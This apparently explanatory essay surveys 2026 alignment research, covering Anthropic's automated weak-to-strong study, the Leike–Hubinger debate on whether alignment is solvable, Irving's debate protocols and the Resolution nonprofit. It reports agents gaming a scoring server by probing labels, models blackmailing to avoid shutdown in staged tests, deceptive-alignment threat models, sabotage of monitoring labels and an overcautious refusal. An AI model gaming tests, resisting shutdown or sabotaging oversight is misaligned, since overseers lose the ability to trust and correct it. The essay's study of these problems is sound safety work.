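In April 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to automate research on this problem. Leike was the last of five authors on the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). They had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR, with a small open model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The main task was predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which had gone badly in 2023.

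Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total across all of them, and reached 0.97. In the example above, the student would score 67% with the humans' result and 89% with the agents'. The agents cost about $18,000. They chose their own experiments and shared results and code with each other. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

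The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so some of their progress probably came from fitting that particular test.

Testing the methods on new data is a better check. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

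The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic had released as a product. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own preferences. Sonnet's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise, because those preferences were too faint on the production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on quirks of the models and data they started with. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so they apparently didn't try the 0.97 method on Sonnet.

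The agents also cheated, repeating the Pong problem with a system much better at finding loopholes. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program to find out. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones.

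Weak-to-strong generalisation is unusually well suited to automation because progress on it can be measured with a single number. Much of alignment research has no such measure, so people would have to judge whether the agents had found anything useful.

### Does alignment look solvable?

Leike made his case for optimism three months before that study, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He admitted that he had been nervous in early 2025, when developers were using far more reinforcement learning and the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, and in staged scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he says did not age well.

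Leike changed his mind mostly because of automated auditing. One AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and another AI judges the model's response. The models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 scored much better than those it released in May. Fairly simple additions to the training data cut blackmail-type misbehaviour to "essentially 0". Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which would make such scores misleading. Leike thinks this played a minor part, because when his colleagues removed a set of training data that was making one model suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and also behaved better.

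He doesn't claim any of this solves the problem of superintelligence. Researchers can still read what today's models write, and he calls this alignment "on easy mode". His group had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could check its work, since this is their own field, and it could work out how to align a superintelligence. Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code.

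Evan Hubinger had argued for a gloomier view two months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), and thanked Leike for comments on it. Hubinger also thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but he argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. The models that schemed did so in reasoning that people could read, and researchers could provoke the scheming with made-up scenarios, so fixing such visible faults is weak evidence that anyone can fix hidden ones.

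He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, so training would reward a model for seeking them. With enough of this training, a model might develop long-term goals. It would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Because its behaviour would look fine, training would have nothing to correct. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route, and thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

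Hubinger supports building automated alignment researchers, but he doubts that they can take over the hard part in time. People would first have to align the automated researcher, which may mean solving some of the hard problems themselves. This seems to me<br>

the most serious of his objections, because a human-level researcher would have to carry out projects lasting weeks or months. Companies would probably train it on tasks of that length, which is just the kind of training that worries him.

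A commenter on Leike's post raised another difficulty, which is that human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. Having the copies repeat each other's experiments, as Leike suggests, might not catch a shared mistake. Geoffrey Irving, Leike's former DeepMind colleague, has his own doubts about automating alignment research.

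The evidence from the rest of 2026 is mixed. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents design training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The best methods worked on all ten and mostly preserved the models' abilities. Leike wasn't an author, but this is the sort of progress he had predicted. But Anthropic cautioned that its audits are only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody had tested whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, which is the stage Hubinger worries about most.

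In July, however, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases show how much a good score depends on which situations the testers think of, though they don't directly refute Leike's "essentially 0", which referred to Anthropic's models on a particular kind of test. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions both in tests and in the company's own use of it.

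Joe Benton, a co-author of the April study, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He pointed to hundreds of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to Anthropic models that had manipulated people online. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

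Benton was writing days after Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

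Leike could accept most of that, since he also calls the problem unsolved. He plans to hand it to an automated researcher. By late 2026, the agents had shown that they could do well on alignment problems with a clear score, but not that they could be trusted on problems without one. The Superalignment team's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

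## Geoffrey Irving: from DeepMind to the UK government and Resolution

Geoffrey Irving is best known for the idea of debate, which predates his move from OpenAI to DeepMind. He has a doctorate in computational physics, and he worked on simulations at Pixar and then at Google Brain before joining OpenAI in 2017. Debate gives an AI system an opponent to help people judge work they can't assess alone, whereas Leike's recursive reward modelling gives those people AI assistants.

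### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system states an answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

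In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to mention the most important thing the other left out. This depends on the paper's central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

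A debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge can only check one number at a time. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and the judge can check it. Irving and his co-authors proved more generally that if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

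They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
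|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages in the debate columns are the share of images on which the honest program won. In the last column it had to beat all nine possible wrong digits, so the improvement is real, though much of it came from making the liar choose a digit in advance. The setting also gave the honest program an important advantage, because a debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, whereas a liar in a verbal debate can invent evidence.

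### The flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes had been a research assistant to DeepMind's Shane Legg, according to AXRP (2021). Irving hired her at OpenAI, and she later founded METR. She and Paul Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used vague words whose meaning they could change later. Barnes and Christiano revised the rules to prevent each trick, but eventually found one they couldn't prevent.

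In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and described how a debater could create it. A debater with a wrong answer picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the claim, builds on it, and repeats the process. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand (1/2¹⁰, if they are independent). The argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is.

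The honest debater can only say that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find the mistake 1% of the time.

For example, if someone multiplies two huge primes, a quick test shows that the result isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A liar can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but they found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. They concluded that debate might only work for arguments that are fairly short compared with the computing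 power used in training, or that remain correct despite a few errors. This is a serious restriction because experts are often right for reasons they can't spell out step by step.

### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the game so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them when she is wrong. She also gets a reward at the start that depends on how likely Bob thought her original answer was to be correct.

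Suppose Alice's argument has five steps, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each step an 80% chance of being true but says the argument as a whole fails. If Alice bets that 80% is too low for some step, she gains 0.2 points four times out of five and loses 0.8 points the other time. Her average gain is (0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0. Hiding the flaw from Bob no longer earns her anything, because she can't find it either.

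An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the right answer to every smaller claim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole proof fail.

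Bob doesn't need stability to beat a false argument. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, so it could be safe but not very useful. It also has a practical limit, because the bound on the computation Bob needs grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. The bound includes a factor of about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

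The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error. The theorem also doesn't establish whether real language models would learn to play the game well, a question Brown-Cohen and colleagues left to future experiments. Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that nobody had a good solution to obfuscated arguments.

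### Sparrow and the racist poems

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented a chatbot called Sparrow. Irving was the paper's last author, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were co-authors. The team trained Sparrow from Chinchilla with RLHF and gave it 23 written rules. For example, it was not supposed to threaten anyone, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. It could also search Google and show the user its evidence.

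The researchers asked people to try to make Sparrow break one particular rule at a time, and Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. Judges agreed with each other more when asked about specific rules than when asked whether a conversation was harmful in general. Their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, people found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

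Training didn't make Sparrow better than simpler versions of the model at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the people doing the testing. The rules also couldn't catch bias that appears only across many answers. For example, a chatbot might never say that women make bad scientists but still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow's stereotyping significantly worse on a test with ambiguous questions and slightly worse on another test.

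Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team trained Sparrow on some poems so that it could write poetry too. It still answered factual questions without saying anything racist, but it was also "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Its good behaviour on factual questions hadn't carried over to poetry.

This is why Irving doubts that a model that behaves well now will keep doing so once it is smarter than people. He says he had the same disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew. One objection is that Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and a better model would see that a rule against racism covers poems. Irving answered that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. That is a fair example of a strong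 model generalising badly, but because the model was being too careful, it is only weak evidence that strong models will become dangerous on unfamiliar tasks.

### Inside the British government

Irving joined AISI in April 2024. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He had also felt uneasy at the labs, where safety research can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought he should take the government job.

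AISI was mostly testing models for dangerous abilities when Irving arrived. He spent much of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. He told 80,000 Hours that a government institute, unlike a lab, could advise ministers directly and work with national security agencies, which know things about some of the risks that outsiders don't. He said other governments also took work by independent groups such as METR more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own research than when the groups presented it themselves.

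His team also ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners, and grew to about £30 million. Its first grants, announced in February 2026, went to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund was meant to bring mathematicians, computer scientists and others into alignment research, which had attracted few of them.

Irving left AISI in 2026 because his partner needed to be in the United States, and the San Francisco Bay Area was the only other place where he felt he could do his work. In June, AISI still listed him as chief scientist and named Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who has also worked at DeepMind, as its research director. Henry de Zoete, a long-time government adviser on technology, became director of the institute in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives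 to top team* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone has replaced Irving as chief scientist.

### Resolution

Irving's new organisation launched as Sequent in June 2026 and soon changed its name to Resolution. It is a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, and he is its chief scientist. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. One founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

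Resolution argues in its launch post that the big labs have put nearly all their effort into experiments on current models, and that such experiments can't give anyone much confidence about superintelligence before it exists. Resolution wants to combine experiments with theory, and to try many approaches at once because any of them might fail. These approaches include scalable oversight, the theory of how neural networks learn, game theory, and the study of "personas", the bundles of related traits that models pick up from human writing. For example, researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising dictators. If researchers understood why such traits go together, they might be able to keep the good ones together as a model becomes more capable.

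One of Resolution's aims is to prove *asymptotic guarantees*. Under such a guarantee, a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if the developer uses enough data and training time. Suppose someone proved that the chance was at most 1/√*n* after *n* training examples (an invented formula). Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% would then take 10,000 examples, and 0.1% would take a million. Many such proofs don't establish how much data and training time is enough, and a developer might run out of time or money long before reaching that amount. Researchers have proved guarantees like this for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either, but it hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

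Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Resolution a $160 million grant six weeks after they first discussed it. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

### Can AI do the research?

Resolution plans to spend much of the money on AI agents that do research. This is a little surprising, because Irving had just co-written a paper on how such a plan could go disastrously wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers plans like Leike's, in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. It warns that the agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even if they are honest and don't sabotage the work.

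Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced model is safe, since that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers must instead run substitute tests and judge what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and people judge it unreliably. An agent trained on human approval will learn to avoid only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name from which the model can tell that it is a test.

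Combining the results is hard even if each is sound. Suppose ten papers find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues say debate wouldn't solve this, because existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain evidence when the pieces depend on each other.

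Other sciences recover from similar problems because later work exposes the mistakes. Irving thinks the same is true of making AI more capable. He told 80,000 Hours that an early version of AlphaGo seemed superhuman when it played against itself, but then lost badly to a person. DeepMind noticed and fixed the problem. A developer who makes a similar mistake about the alignment of a superintelligence may not get a chance to correct it.

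Neither the April study of weak-to-strong generalisation nor the August experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour answers this objection, because both gave the agents clear scores to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full write-up of the August experiment, cites Bowkis and colleagues and acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

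Resolution argues that theory is better suited to automation. A computer can check a proof, so an agent can't get a false one accepted by making it sound convincing. Experiments can then test whether the theory describes real models, and people with good judgement can choose which questions to pursue. In its launch post, Resolution also cited agents' rapid improvement at coding and mathematics, but acknowledged that automation may not work in time.

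This is a reasonable answer to part of the problem, since careful checking can find errors like the one in the prover-estimator theorem. But a proof checker can't determine whether real arguments about AI safety are stable in the way the theorem needs. Someone still has to choose the definitions and decide whether they fit the world. Resolution says this may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Irving and his co-authors didn't trust agents to make this kind of judgement.

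### Should safety researchers leave the labs?

Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He argues that the companies already employ a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds little, and if one leaves, colleagues will probably pick up some of the work. Governments have very few, and AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. He agrees that it would probably be bad if everyone left the companies.

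One argument for staying at a company is that researchers there can study its best models before release, see how it trains them and run experiments at full scale. Resolution concedes this, and expects that companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack very good security. Irving replies that researchers have made some of the most interesting discoveries about personas on small open models. Small models may be less useful for studying problems that only appear in the largest ones.

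Staff can also influence what a company does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's character. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now funds Irving's project.) When Carlsmith announced the move, he said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but he thought the work was worth doing from the inside. Resolution depends to some extent on people like him, because if it finds a safer way to train models, someone at a lab will have to persuade the company to use it.

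The founders also stayed outside because they "might need to yell". If they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly. An employee can raise the same concerns internally but may find it harder to tell the public that the employer should stop.

Irving's argument is convincing for a researcher whose work others at the company could easily take over. It is weaker for the few people who help decide how a company trains its models or whether it releases them, because nobody in government can currently do that job.

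Irving is calling for a slowdown in AI development. When 80,000 Hours asked when the right time would be, he said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put it in the past. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it takes ten or twenty. He believes even a pause of a few months could help, because the safest training methods may be two to ten times slower than the others, and no company will choose them during a race.

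He recognises that a slowdown would be hard to arrange and would affect some companies and countries more than others. It would also delay real benefits, though he expects businesses to spend years learning to use the models they already have. He thinks fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs and a few national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they agreed. The heads of the labs say they can't slow down alone. Irving grants that this argument has some merit but calls it a very convenient one for them to make.
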